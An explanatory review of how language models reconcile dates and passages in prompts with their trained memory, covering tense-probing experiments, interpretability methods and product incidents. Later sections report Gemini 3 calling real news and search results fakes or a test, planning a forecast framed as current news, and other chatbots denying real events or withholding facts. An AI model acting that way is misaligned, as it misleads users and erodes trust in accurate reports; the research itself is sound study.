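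The researchers tested the system prompt more widely, with every target year from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year matched the target in 94.6% of cases and the associative year in 1.7%. These figures come from a single 1-billion-parameter model whose instruction tuning had included the system prompt "The current year is 2023". When the same model was tuned without that line, its declarative year matched in only 50.7% of cases and its associative year in 1.4%. A model may therefore need training on dated prompts before it reliably repeats the date it is given.

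The 1.7% also depends heavily on the choice of targets. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said, so it could match only 12 of the 351 targets. It matched about six of those 12, which are the years a developer might realistically state, though some of those matches would have occurred without any date in the prompt.

A match can also hide a messy result. The researchers therefore calculated a second score, which uses every year instead of just the first crossing:

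associative cross-entropy = −(1/N) × Σ log p(expected tense | year y), summed over all N years

The expected tense is past for years before the target and present or future from the target onwards. The probabilities of these two groups of verbs are rescaled to add up to 1. A perfect model scores 0, and one that always gave both groups equal probability would score about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The prompted model scored 0.91 for 2029, although its associative year matched that target exactly. The model tuned on examples shifted towards 2058 scored 1.52. Only the edits to verb tense, which scored 0.10 or less, produced a clean switch from past to present or future tense at the target year.

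Prompting worked better on some other models, as the next table shows. Each figure is the share of the 351 target years that the model matched exactly.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

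van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that no method they tried changes both years at once. That describes the small OLMo model fairly well, but a system prompt did change both in Qwen3.5 27B for more than half of the targets, including many that no real prompt would contain. Size alone does not explain the differences, since Gemma 3 27B did worse than the 12B version on both measures. None of the models in the table is among the strongest now available, so it's unclear how far the separation between the two years persists in those.

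### Whether verb tense measures an assumption about the present

A model could produce the right tense without any general assumption about the current year. Text written before 2024 usually has past verbs after "In 2015" and future verbs after "In 2035", and a model that had learned only those pairings would show an associative year near its cutoff. Word counts from OLMo 2's training data support this explanation because the text itself shows a similar switch from past to future verbs.

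van Adrichem and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the wording. It held for several other openings. They also tested 12 sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2020" and the same sentence with "is". Both versions became more probable towards the cutoff and much less probable after it. This may only reflect how often each year appears in the training text, so it is weak evidence about the choice of tense.

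The tense signal disappeared when the prompt named an event instead of a year. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo models favoured past-tense verbs, although those Games took place in 2026 and the models' data ended in 2023. The models may not have learned the date, and "during" often introduces an account of something past. Still, the researchers found no clear shift across the 29 events tested, where a general assumption about the present should have had some effect.

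When asked for the most recent instance of 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the Summer Olympics, the pre-trained OLMo models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time. The verbs a model uses can therefore imply a much later year than the facts it gives. After instruction tuning, the models declined to answer more than half of the questions.

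The associative year is best described as a habit of language that reflects the dates in the training text. The habit can still cause errors, for example if a model told that it is 2028 writes that an election "will take place" in 2026. But it does not show which facts the model will treat as current, and a stated date may affect which facts those are even if the habit does not change.

*The Other Mind* (2025) describes a test in which models judged how similar pairs of years were, a task that does not involve verbs. In larger models, the judgements centred on a reference year, and differences between years counted for less the further the years were from it. This may be a purer measure of a model's position in time, but it does not show whether the model uses that position to answer questions.

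A better test would ask several questions whose answers depend on the current date. Suppose the system prompt gives the date as 1 March 2027. The model should tell someone born in January 1990 that they are 37, treat the 2026 World Cup as finished and warn that Soto may have changed teams since the model was trained. Changing the year to 2028 should raise the age to 38 and make the warning stronger. If these answers change together, while answers to questions unrelated to time stay the same, the model is probably using one assumption about the present. The stated dates should also fall within a few years of the training cutoff, because there is good reason to doubt a prompt that gives the year as 1900.

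### Where the date appears in the prompt

Part of such a test already exists for an event with an exact date. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. Bình Dương, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province an old address belongs to, without giving them any document about the change.

At least 20 of the models had learned about the reform. When the question contained no date, 14 of those 20 usually answered from the old map, giving the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised that rate to as much as 100%, depending on the model. An old address may itself lead a model to use the old map, so a follow-up test left the province out of the address.

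That follow-up used 80 addresses to compare different positions for the date. With today's date in the system prompt and reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. With an "as of" date at the start of the question and reasoning turned on, 7 of 8 models never gave the old province alone. Both the date's position and the use of reasoning changed, so the difference cannot be attributed to position alone. But Phan and Nguyen also report that most models gave fewer outdated answers when the same date was in the question instead of the system prompt. They planned this comparison after seeing their first results and ran each test once, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

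One possible explanation is that a date in the question directly specifies the time the answer should apply to, much as dates do in sentences from the training text. A date in the system prompt is background information, and the model must infer that it affects the answer. Reasoning may help with that step.

The Vietnamese reform may also be an unusually hard case, because almost everything written about the old provinces predates it. Phan and Nguyen cite a study by Hossain and colleagues (2026), in which four pre-trained models gave a higher probability to an earlier officeholder than to a later one in only 4% to 10% of the changes tested. Adding a line with the date reversed the order in 61% to 81% of those cases.

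Other tests have found less benefit from stating a date. Nakshatri and colleagues added a "current date" to their open questions, which changed accuracy by about one point on average and by less than five points for any model and subject. But the dates they used were before each model's cutoff, so they gave no reason to answer with the model's newest information. Wallat and colleagues stated both the date and the cutoff, and Phan and Nguyen describe the resulting gains as mostly small. A date can only help a model select among the answers it already has, unless the prompt also contains the new information.

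## Evidence from inside the model

Comparing answers can show that a passage or date in the prompt changed what a model wrote, but not how. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record the numbers it computes between receiving the prompt and producing a word, then alter some of them and see whether the answer changes.

### How information moves through a model

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, write the step for one layer as:

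xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here xˡ is the residual stream after layer l, aˡ is what the layer's attention heads add, and mˡ is what its MLP adds. An *attention head* copies information to a token from the tokens before it, weighting some more than others. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information already at a single token.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's residual stream into a *logit*, or raw score, for every possible next token. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

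According to earlier work that Ortu and colleagues summarise, MLPs in the early layers add facts about a person or thing to the tokens that name it. Attention heads in later layers then bring the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. In "Soto plays for the Mets. Soto plays for", the remembered team would therefore come from the tokens for Soto's name and the planted team from the token "Mets".

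### Why researchers intervene

Information can be present in a model without affecting its answers, so the classifier that Fierro and colleagues trained to detect mutable facts could not show whether the model used that information when answering. An intervention gives stronger evidence because it changes one internal quantity and keeps the prompt and weights fixed. If the answer changes, that quantity can affect it.

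*Attention knockout* tests whether the answer depends on a connection between two parts of the prompt. Take "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct answer is Juventus:

1. Run the prompt and note the probability of "Juventus".
2. Run it again, but stop the heads in some layers from carrying information from "2020" to Ronaldo's name.
3. Compare the probabilities. If "Juventus" has become less likely, the answer depended on that connection in those layers.

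*Activation patching* tests what a particular state contains:

1. Run the 2020 prompt and save the residual stream at Ronaldo's name after a chosen layer.
2. Run the same prompt with 2010, when Ronaldo played for Real Madrid, and replace the state at the same place with the saved one.
3. Check whether the answer moves towards Juventus. If it does, the saved state contained information about the year that later layers used.

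Researchers often report the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch recovers:

R = (D_patched − D_2010) / (D_2020 − D_2010)

D is the logit of "Juventus" minus the logit of "Real Madrid". If D is −4 in the 2010 run, 4 in the 2020 run and −1 after the patch, R is 3/8, or about 38%.

Both methods need controls, because almost any large disturbance can change an answer. A common control is to make a similar change where it should not matter, such as in randomly chosen heads.

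### Heads that favour memory or context

Early studies looked for individual attention heads that push the model towards one source. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters prompts that named a false capital, such as London for Poland. They calculated how much each of the model's 384 heads favoured the true capital over the false one, and picked out one *memory head*, which favoured the true capital. Multiplying that head's contribution by −0.7 raised the share of answers with the false capital from 26% to 86% and cut the share with the true one from 43% to 4%.

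A negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution instead of just removing it. The result therefore shows that one head can control the answer, but not that it normally supplies most of the memorized fact. Moving the model towards memory was harder, as strengthening the head raised the share of true capitals only to 50%.

The head promotes geographical words in general. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on questions about other subjects, the model gave fewer true answers, fewer planted answers and more invalid ones. The head is therefore probably not a general switch between memory and context.

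Ortu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favoured the planted answer, here "Google", 96% of the time. Two heads accounted for about 70% of the total push towards the true answer, mostly by lowering the logit of the planted answer rather than raising that of the true one. Multiplying these heads' attention to the planted word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. A head can therefore make the remembered answer more likely without retrieving it, by making the model less likely to copy the planted one.

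*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes memory heads and context heads in the later layers of several models. Removing some of these heads increased the use of memory by 44.0% or the use of context by 38.5%, depending on which were removed.

These divisions may be clearest in older models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found that the heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B.

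A preference for context or memory could also be spread over many heads and still appear as a simple pattern in the residual stream. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) identifies a single direction in Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed pattern of numbers whose strength can vary. Changing its strength moved the model between answering from context and answering from memory on three sets of questions. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B had similar directions.

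Models that were better at using the requested source also tended to show a larger difference along this direction between the two requests. The direction may therefore be part of how models follow an instruction about which source to use. It is less clear what determines its strength when the prompt gives no such instruction.

### The same head can help either answer

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) challenged the idea that attention heads have fixed roles as memory or context heads. They gave a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model false capitals, either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph with supporting evidence, and removed heads one at a time. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the planted answer in the single-sentence test.

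| Head (layer, number) | Change in planted answer's probability: one sentence | Change: coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

In the single-sentence test, all four heads lowered the probability of the planted answer. With the paragraph, the last two heads raised it, since removing either one made the planted answer less likely.

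The gains from removing individual heads also did not add together. With the paragraph in the prompt, the model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing one head changes the input to later heads, so their effects can change too.

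Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads contribute to answers from both memory and context. A head may instead always do the same thing, such as lowering the score of a repeated word, with the text determining which answer that favors. Either way, "memory head" describes only a head's effect on a certain kind of prompt.

Steering the model is still possible. Li and colleagues select attention heads that help with every type of conflict they test, record their outputs in an ordinary run, and add scaled copies in a second run. They report that this almost completely reversed the preference for planted answers, even with coherent paragraphs.

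Findings about roughly where in the network the conflict occurs have replicated better than findings about the roles of single heads. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers, a method known as the *logit lens*, to see which capital each layer favoured. In every model family they tested, the true and planted capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network. In GPT-2 small, Ortu and colleagues saw the planted answer pull ahead after the fifth of 12 layers.

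### Changing the output probabilities

It's possible to shift the balance without knowing which components produce it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed *context-aware decoding*. The model calculates the next-token probabilities with and without the passage, and the method exaggerates the difference:

p_new(y) ∝ p(y | c, q) × [ p(y | c, q) / p(y | q) ]^α

Here y is a possible next token, c is the passage, q is the question plus any answer text written so far, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

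Suppose the model's closed-book probabilities are 0.8 for the Padres and 0.2 for the Mets. A passage about Soto's move changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, so the Padres are still ahead. With α = 1, the calculation is:

- Padres: 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.8) = 0.45
- Mets: 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.2) = 0.80

After rescaling, the Padres have a probability of 0.36 and the Mets 0.64, so the model now answers "Mets". Setting α to 0 gives the model's ordinary answer with the passage, and setting it to −1 gives the closed-book answer.

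Shi and colleagues report a 14.3% gain for LLaMA on measures of summary factuality, and say the method is especially effective when the passage contradicts the model's memory. This suits summarising, where the model should follow the passage, but the formula increases the influence of a forged passage just as much as that of a true one. Researchers are still developing variants, including *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026).

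### How a year in the question selects a fact

The experiments above tested conflicts between a passage and the model's memory. A year in the question creates a different problem, because the model may have stored several answers, each correct for a different year, and has to select the right one. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identified "temporal heads", attention heads specialised for recalling time-specific facts. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) traced how information about the year reaches the answer.

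They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts like the one about Ronaldo, each preceded by five completed examples about other people or organisations. They kept a fact only if the model answered correctly for at least two years in which the correct answers differed. Most tests compared two prompts that differed only in the year.

Attention knockout revealed two routes from the year, one to the person's name and one to the last token of the prompt. Blocking the first did the most damage in the early and middle layers, while blocking the second did damage from the middle layers onwards. Blocking the connection from the year to the other words, such as "played", had little effect.

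Patching the state at the person's name from the 2020 prompt into the 2010 prompt raised the logit of the 2020 answer and lowered that of the 2010 answer, but barely changed the logits of answers for other years. The date therefore seems to influence the answer through the state at the name, by favouring what was true of that person in that year.

Niwa and colleagues checked whether the patch had transferred only a general signal for "2020". They estimated that signal from the average difference between the two years for other people, then added it to the state at the name. This recovered at most 10% of the difference between the two prompts, compared with 24% to 38% for the person's own state.

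The model's internal state at the name must still reach the end of the prompt. The researchers looked for attention heads whose attention to the name changed when the prompt asked about a different relation, such as the person's school instead of their team. Removing what the most sensitive tenth of the heads carried from the name changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts. Doing the same to similar heads chosen at random changed it in only 8% to 12%. The researchers chose the heads using one set of facts and tested them on another, so chance patterns in the first set are unlikely to explain the result.

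The researchers also transferred only the signal that the last token received directly from the year, which recovered 37% to 49% of the difference between the prompts. When they held the MLPs at the last token fixed, the same transfer recovered almost nothing. Attention therefore brings the year to the end of the prompt, and MLPs there turn it into a preference for one answer.

The two routes seem to work in parallel. Each route alone usually still helped the correct answer, and the separate gains added up to within 7% of the gain from both. Weakening the route through the name did not strengthen the other. Together they accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's effect, so some information takes other paths.

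The balance between the two routes depends on the type of fact. The route through the name accounted for 64% to 75% of the combined effect for offices people held, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. The answer to a question about Soto's team would therefore probably depend more on the direct route.

The routes could depend on word order, because a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. The route through the name requires the year to come before the name, which it doesn't in "Which team did Soto play for in 2023?" Niwa and colleagues tested only English prompts that began with the year, because moving it would have changed the sentence in other ways. They also did not test a line stating today's date, so it remains unknown whether such a line uses the same routes.

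### Comparing a date with an expiry date

*Stale-Document Poisoning* reports a patching experiment on the evaluation date, the stated current date that determines whether an old document still applies. The experiment used Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, the two large models that usually switched answers correctly once the prompt gave an expiry date. It copied each model's internal state at the evaluation date from a prompt in which the document was valid into one in which it had expired. This shifted the preference towards the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen and 7.82 in Llama. Similar patches at the document's own date changed the preference by only 0.04 and 0.03 logits.

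These figures follow almost automatically from the experiment's design. The patch was applied at layer 0, where information about the date has hardly begun to spread through the prompt. The two prompts differed only in the evaluation date, so replacing that date's state at layer 0 is much like editing the date in the text. Without patching, the difference between the two prompts was 23.07 logits in Qwen and 7.78 in Llama. The near-zero controls are also unsurprising, since the document's date was the same in both prompts.

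When Ahmed and colleagues traced the effect through later layers, they found that the patched date began to affect the state at the end of the prompt around layer 31 in Llama and layer 55 in Qwen. In Llama, 75% of the effect had arrived by layer 39, and in Qwen, 80% had arrived by layer 63. Attention contributed most of the effect where it first appeared, although MLPs contributed more at one later layer in Qwen.

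The researchers picked promising heads using ten questions and tested them on ten others. Eight of the ten heads in Qwen and seven of the 15 in Llama still had a statistically significant effect. They then tried the same heads on ordinary date comparisons and on deciding whether a number passed a threshold. For each task, the table shows how much of the total effect the researchers reproduced by patching each of three groups of these heads.

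| Heads | Whether the document applies | Date comparison | Number threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 31 | 12.8% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama, layer 39 | 38.7% | 36.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen, layer 55 | 7.7% | 6.2% | 1.3% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models use a general comparison mechanism, not one dedicated to time. The heads in Llama's layer 39 fit this conclusion well, but those in Qwen contributed little to number thresholds. The task also requires only general comparison when the prompt already contains the expiry date.

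### Verb tense and the stated year

van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the internal sources of the associative year, which they infer from verb tense, and the declarative year, which the model states when asked. For verb tense, they used a program to search OLMo 2 7B for a direction that distinguished years calling for the past tense from later ones. They found one at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. Replacing its value with the value from another year reliably changed the tense to suit that other year.

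A randomly chosen direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, which were the cases where the tense was supposed to stay the same. Values taken from phrases such as "In summary there" also mostly failed, but values from four-digit numbers in sums, such as 1789, worked more than 90% of the time in early layers and 35% of the time by layer 22. The direction therefore seems to respond at first to any number that looks like a year, and only later to depend on whether the text uses it as one.

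To test what affects the year a model states, the researchers switched off attention or MLPs for one token at a time, in groups of five layers. They used four prompt wordings, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The first token often mattered most, even when it was unrelated to time, probably because models attend heavily to the first token regardless of its content. The other influential tokens and layers varied with the wording.

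The two years probably depend on different processes, which would help explain why editing one left the other almost unchanged. This was likely from the start, because "In 2015 there" gives the model a year to classify, while "Date today:" requires it to produce one. Failing to find a consistent path for the stated year is also weaker evidence than finding one for verb tense, because disrupting a heavily used first token can affect almost any answer.

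### Why failures are harder to explain

Most of these experiments use only cases in which the model already shows the behavior being studied. Ortu and colleagues used only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement. Niwa and colleagues kept only correct answers that changed with the year. The experiment that patched the evaluation date used 20 questions per model on which the preference already switched. Researchers can trace a working process this way, but they learn little about why it fails elsewhere.

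Ahmed and colleagues examined failures in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that the models answered correctly until the prompt included an outdated document. The logit lens suggested that the document suppressed the correct answer mainly in the second half of the network. But replacing the internal state at the end of the prompt with the one from a run without the document restored the preference for the correct answer in only one of 39 cases in Qwen and two of 37 in Llama. This may be because the models could still draw directly on the document when producing later words in the answer.

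The researchers also tried pushing Qwen along a direction associated with correct answers. The best setting corrected two of 14 medical answers and one of 14 legal ones, no better than random directions.

Even the apparent suppression in later layers did not track the model's behaviour well. Telling Llama to follow the document more than doubled the share of correct medical answers it abandoned, but the average suppression stayed between 1.76 and 1.85. Most of the instruction's effect must therefore come from something this measurement does not capture.

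Model size is another obstacle. The tracing by Niwa and colleagues required about 150 times as many runs of the model per question as ordinary prediction, so larger models took a lot of computation to study. Smaller models had stored too few facts that change over time to be useful. Outside researchers usually cannot apply these methods to the strongest commercial models, because the companies keep the weights private.

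## What happens in products people use

A laboratory test usually gives a model one passage and one question. A chat product adds a system prompt that the user may not see, often a line with the date, and a search tool that may not run. The user can also argue with the answer. Most public evidence about conflicts between prompt and memory in these products comes from single conversations that someone found strange enough to publish. These conversations show that a failure can happen, but not how often.

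### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 rejected the correct year when a user supplied it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, had access to the model a day before its release. According to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana, the model's pre-training data ended in 2024, and when Karpathy told it that the date was 17 November 2025, it responded that he was trying to trick it. He gave it news stories, pictures and search results as proof, but it labelled them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images.

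Karpathy then realised he had not switched on the model's search tool. With the tool on, the model confirmed the date and the headlines he had shown it, including one about a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI. It apologised and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong."

The model therefore rejected the news from the user but accepted it from its own tool. But switching on the tool added evidence, changed where the evidence came from and let the model choose its own searches, all at the same time. The report does not include the system prompt or the full conversation, so it is unclear whether anything besides Karpathy's messages stated the date. The model's first replies may also have made it less likely to change its answer later. Jeripity Venkata found that some models follow a document less often when their own earlier answer is in the conversation.

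An older Gemini model had made a similar mistake. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes a reasoning trace that attributed dates in 2025 to a fault in their system clock. When the user asked about this, the reply included an apology but still described 3 April 2025 as "about a year from now".

### Reasonable answers from strange reasoning

Search did not remove the problem from Gemini 3's reasoning. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, Jeff Kaufman (2026) describes asking the model about current events in February 2026 and reading its reasoning traces. When he asked who leads the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth. But its trace included this comment on the search results, which were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term: "That screams alternate reality or satire to me."

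Another question was about the US vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*, a political talk show. In its reasoning trace, the model called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that someone was testing it. It took the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further support. The date line made this model more suspicious, whereas in the study by Wallat and colleagues one had helped gpt-oss-20b accept a passage it had first treated as hypothetical. The model still planned to answer as if the search results were real.

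Kaufman also asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. In its trace, the model considered a wrong system clock, a fictional setting and a request for predictions, then decided to write a forecast "framed as 'current news.'" This is riskier because a forecast can include events that have not happened.

Kaufman says Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer but spent a lot of time and text on these scenarios. He gives no count, and he quotes the final answer to only one of his four questions. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes similar reasoning while the model edited a nonfiction newsletter about AI, which it treated in its trace as "a purely fictional scenario". The post adds that Google shows users a lightly summarised trace, so some of the wording may come from the summary.

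Most experiments on conflicts between the prompt and a model's memory score only the final answer. They would count the Hegseth reply as an ordinary case of following the context and miss the doubts in the reasoning trace.

### Failing to search and rejecting what a search finds

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). That version had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Perplexity, which advertises real-time web sources, also denied the capture and stated that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". According to Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

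These denials resemble Gemini's replies to Karpathy, but Gemini had the news in its prompt and called it fake. The question to Perplexity, at least, assumed the capture had happened, but neither account mentions an attached article. As far as the published details show, ChatGPT contradicted the news with no report of it in its context. In a third possible case, a search runs but returns only old pages.

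| Failure | What the model has to work with | Possible example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not search | The question and its memory | ChatGPT on 3 January | Searching more readily, or admitting that it cannot know |
| The search misses the news | Outdated or irrelevant pages | Perplexity on the same day | Better search results |
| It rejects the news | Correct, recent reports | Gemini 3 with search off | A change in how the model judges surprising evidence |

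Perplexity's place in the table is a guess, because it may have answered from memory. A spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that the flag could have led the system to use less computation on the question and rely on old data.

*Wired* called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff, but Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR. When the Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center attributes the first answer to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Live searches cost more and take longer, so products use automated systems to decide which questions need one. Companies don't disclose how these systems work.

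The second test shows that ChatGPT could overcome its cutoff by searching, but not why it apparently failed to search the first time. Far more had been published about the raid by 5 January. Marcus found the problem gone within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched it, but gives no direct evidence. The same system might also search one time and not another when given the same question. Still, the Tow Center's explanation fits the results of Phukan and colleagues, whose models usually missed a recent death because they had not run a search that could reveal it.

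Failing to search does not fully explain a flat denial, because a model with data up to September 2024 could have replied that it had no information about January 2026. Perplexity's answer specified "late 2025" only for the claim that Maduro was still president. Its denial of an invasion had no date attached, so CJR is too generous in calling the answer technically accurate because of that date. CJR objects more convincingly that the reply blamed misinformation for the user's question, which could lead people to distrust accurate news.

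### Two dates in one prompt

Products can also give a model two different dates. In February 2026, a developer was testing a scheduling program and needed the date to stay the same in every run. As the developer explains in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, the program's prompt contained search results from a particular day, and the model had to choose the next suitable date. OpenAI was adding the real date to the prompt where the developer couldn't see it.

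In a simplified test, the developer told four models, "Behave as though today's date is 2026-02-06," and asked each for the date. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models gave 6 February. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, with the explanation that it was following a system message that conflicted with the developer's instruction.

Both dates were plausible, so the disagreement was about whose text had priority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the order of authority that the company set out in September 2025 for its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. System messages rank above developers' instructions, which rank above users' requests. GPT-5 mini's answer is consistent with that ranking, but the two lines did not really contradict each other. A model can accept that today is 12 February and still behave as though it were the 6th, so the request for "the date" could have meant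 either.

The test also can't be used to compare companies, because the post reports only one reply per model and the Gemini models may have received only the developer's date. It does suggest that if a provider adds a date that developers can't remove, a test of scheduling may partly measure how the model resolves conflicting dates. Any date can also cause small random changes in test scores.

A knowledge cutoff stated in a hidden system prompt can cause trouble too. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, the user dmarkin reports that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, cited its system prompt and said it could not reliably state later facts. Another poster reproduced the problem and pointed out that OpenAI's documentation gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025. A third had obtained news from as late as June 2025 from the model without web search. If these reports are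 right, the model followed a false line in its prompt and withheld facts it could have recalled. Gemini made the opposite mistake with Karpathy, relying on its memory when the prompt was right.

### What developers tell models about dates

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2024) includes a July 2024 system prompt that stated the current date and when Claude's knowledge was last updated. The company's recent prompts also explain how to use this information. The November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5 gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff. For questions such as who holds an office, Anthropic instructs Claude to give its latest information, warn that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. Claude is also instructed to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after the cutoff that it can't check. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) gives nearly the same instructions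 with a cutoff of June 2026.

Under these rules, a model without search should not deny that Maduro was captured or call a pasted news article fake, but it should not confirm the news either. A user with an accurate report and a user with a forgery would both get a noncommittal reply. That is reasonable when the model has no way to check, though it makes the model less useful to people who just want to discuss the news.

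Anthropic treats facts in its own system prompt differently. It tells Opus 5 to confirm that the company suspended access to two models in June 2026, and specifies that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". This suggests Anthropic thought the model might deny the suspension even with the facts in the prompt. In effect, the instruction lets the model believe a surprising claim because Anthropic supplied it.

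These prompts cover only part of Claude's use. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search on, so outsiders can't see what Claude is told about surprising search results. The prompts also don't apply to developers who use the model through Anthropic's API, the interface for building software on it. Even where the prompts apply, the model may not follow them.

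An October 2025 update to OpenAI's Model Spec clarified that models may sometimes treat tool outputs, such as search results, as having implicit authority if this matches what the user wants. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified in the Spec how models should handle false or unsupported premises in a question. The Maduro question shows why such guidance is hard to write, since a premise about recent events can look false to a model only because the model's memory is out of date. The Model Spec's order of authority does not solve this, because it mainly ranks instructions and cannot settle whether a news report is true.

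### Why a product might reject what laboratory models accept

In laboratory tests, models often accepted false passages, including some very odd ones, whereas Gemini 3 rejected true reports. Part of this contrast probably arises because people are more likely to post about a model that rejects the date than about one that accepts it. Kaufman's observations support this, because Gemini usually gave reasonable answers despite its doubts. The tasks also differ, because a test prompt that supplies a passage and asks a question about it implies that the model should use the passage, while Karpathy was asking the model to accept that it was wrong about the date.

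At least three further explanations are possible. All of them are hypotheses, since no published experiment has tested them on these products.

*The news was implausible.* In ClashEval, models returned to their own answers as the errors in a document became more extreme. The capture of a president is much more surprising than a baseball transfer. Plausibility explains less about Karpathy's case, because a delayed video game is ordinary news. The year seems to have made it implausible. In Kaufman's traces, dates in 2026 were also repeatedly treated as a sign of fiction. If so, a model should accept the same reports more readily with the years removed.

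Whether evidence comes from the user or from the model's own search may affect whether the model finally accepts it, but may not remove the model's suspicion. Gemini accepted the news only after its own tool had found it, and a user can easily forge an article or a screenshot. But Kaufman's Gemini was suspicious even of results from its own searches. In the controlled tests by Li and colleagues, models trusted documents only slightly more than users once the claims had natural wording.

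*Training against manipulation made the model too suspicious.* Developers want models to resist deception. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, lists the risk that a third party misleads the assistant, such as through malicious instructions hidden in a website. Training a model to resist such attacks could make it doubt any text that presents an unexpected situation. Gemini's talk of tricks and tests fits this idea, but it could equally have come from training on artificial scenarios with invented dates, or from the many discussions of hoaxes on the web. These cases don't show what training Gemini 3 received. Good training could also, in principle, teach a model to resist a hidden instruction without doubting the facts around it.

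The first of the three explanations has the most support, because researchers have varied plausibility directly and the traces mention the dates. The explanation based on the user's role fits the change in Karpathy's conversation, but it rests on that single case. The only evidence for the training explanation is the model's choice of words. A company that has versions of a model from before and after its security training could test this explanation by giving both the same recent news, once as a user's message and once as a search result.
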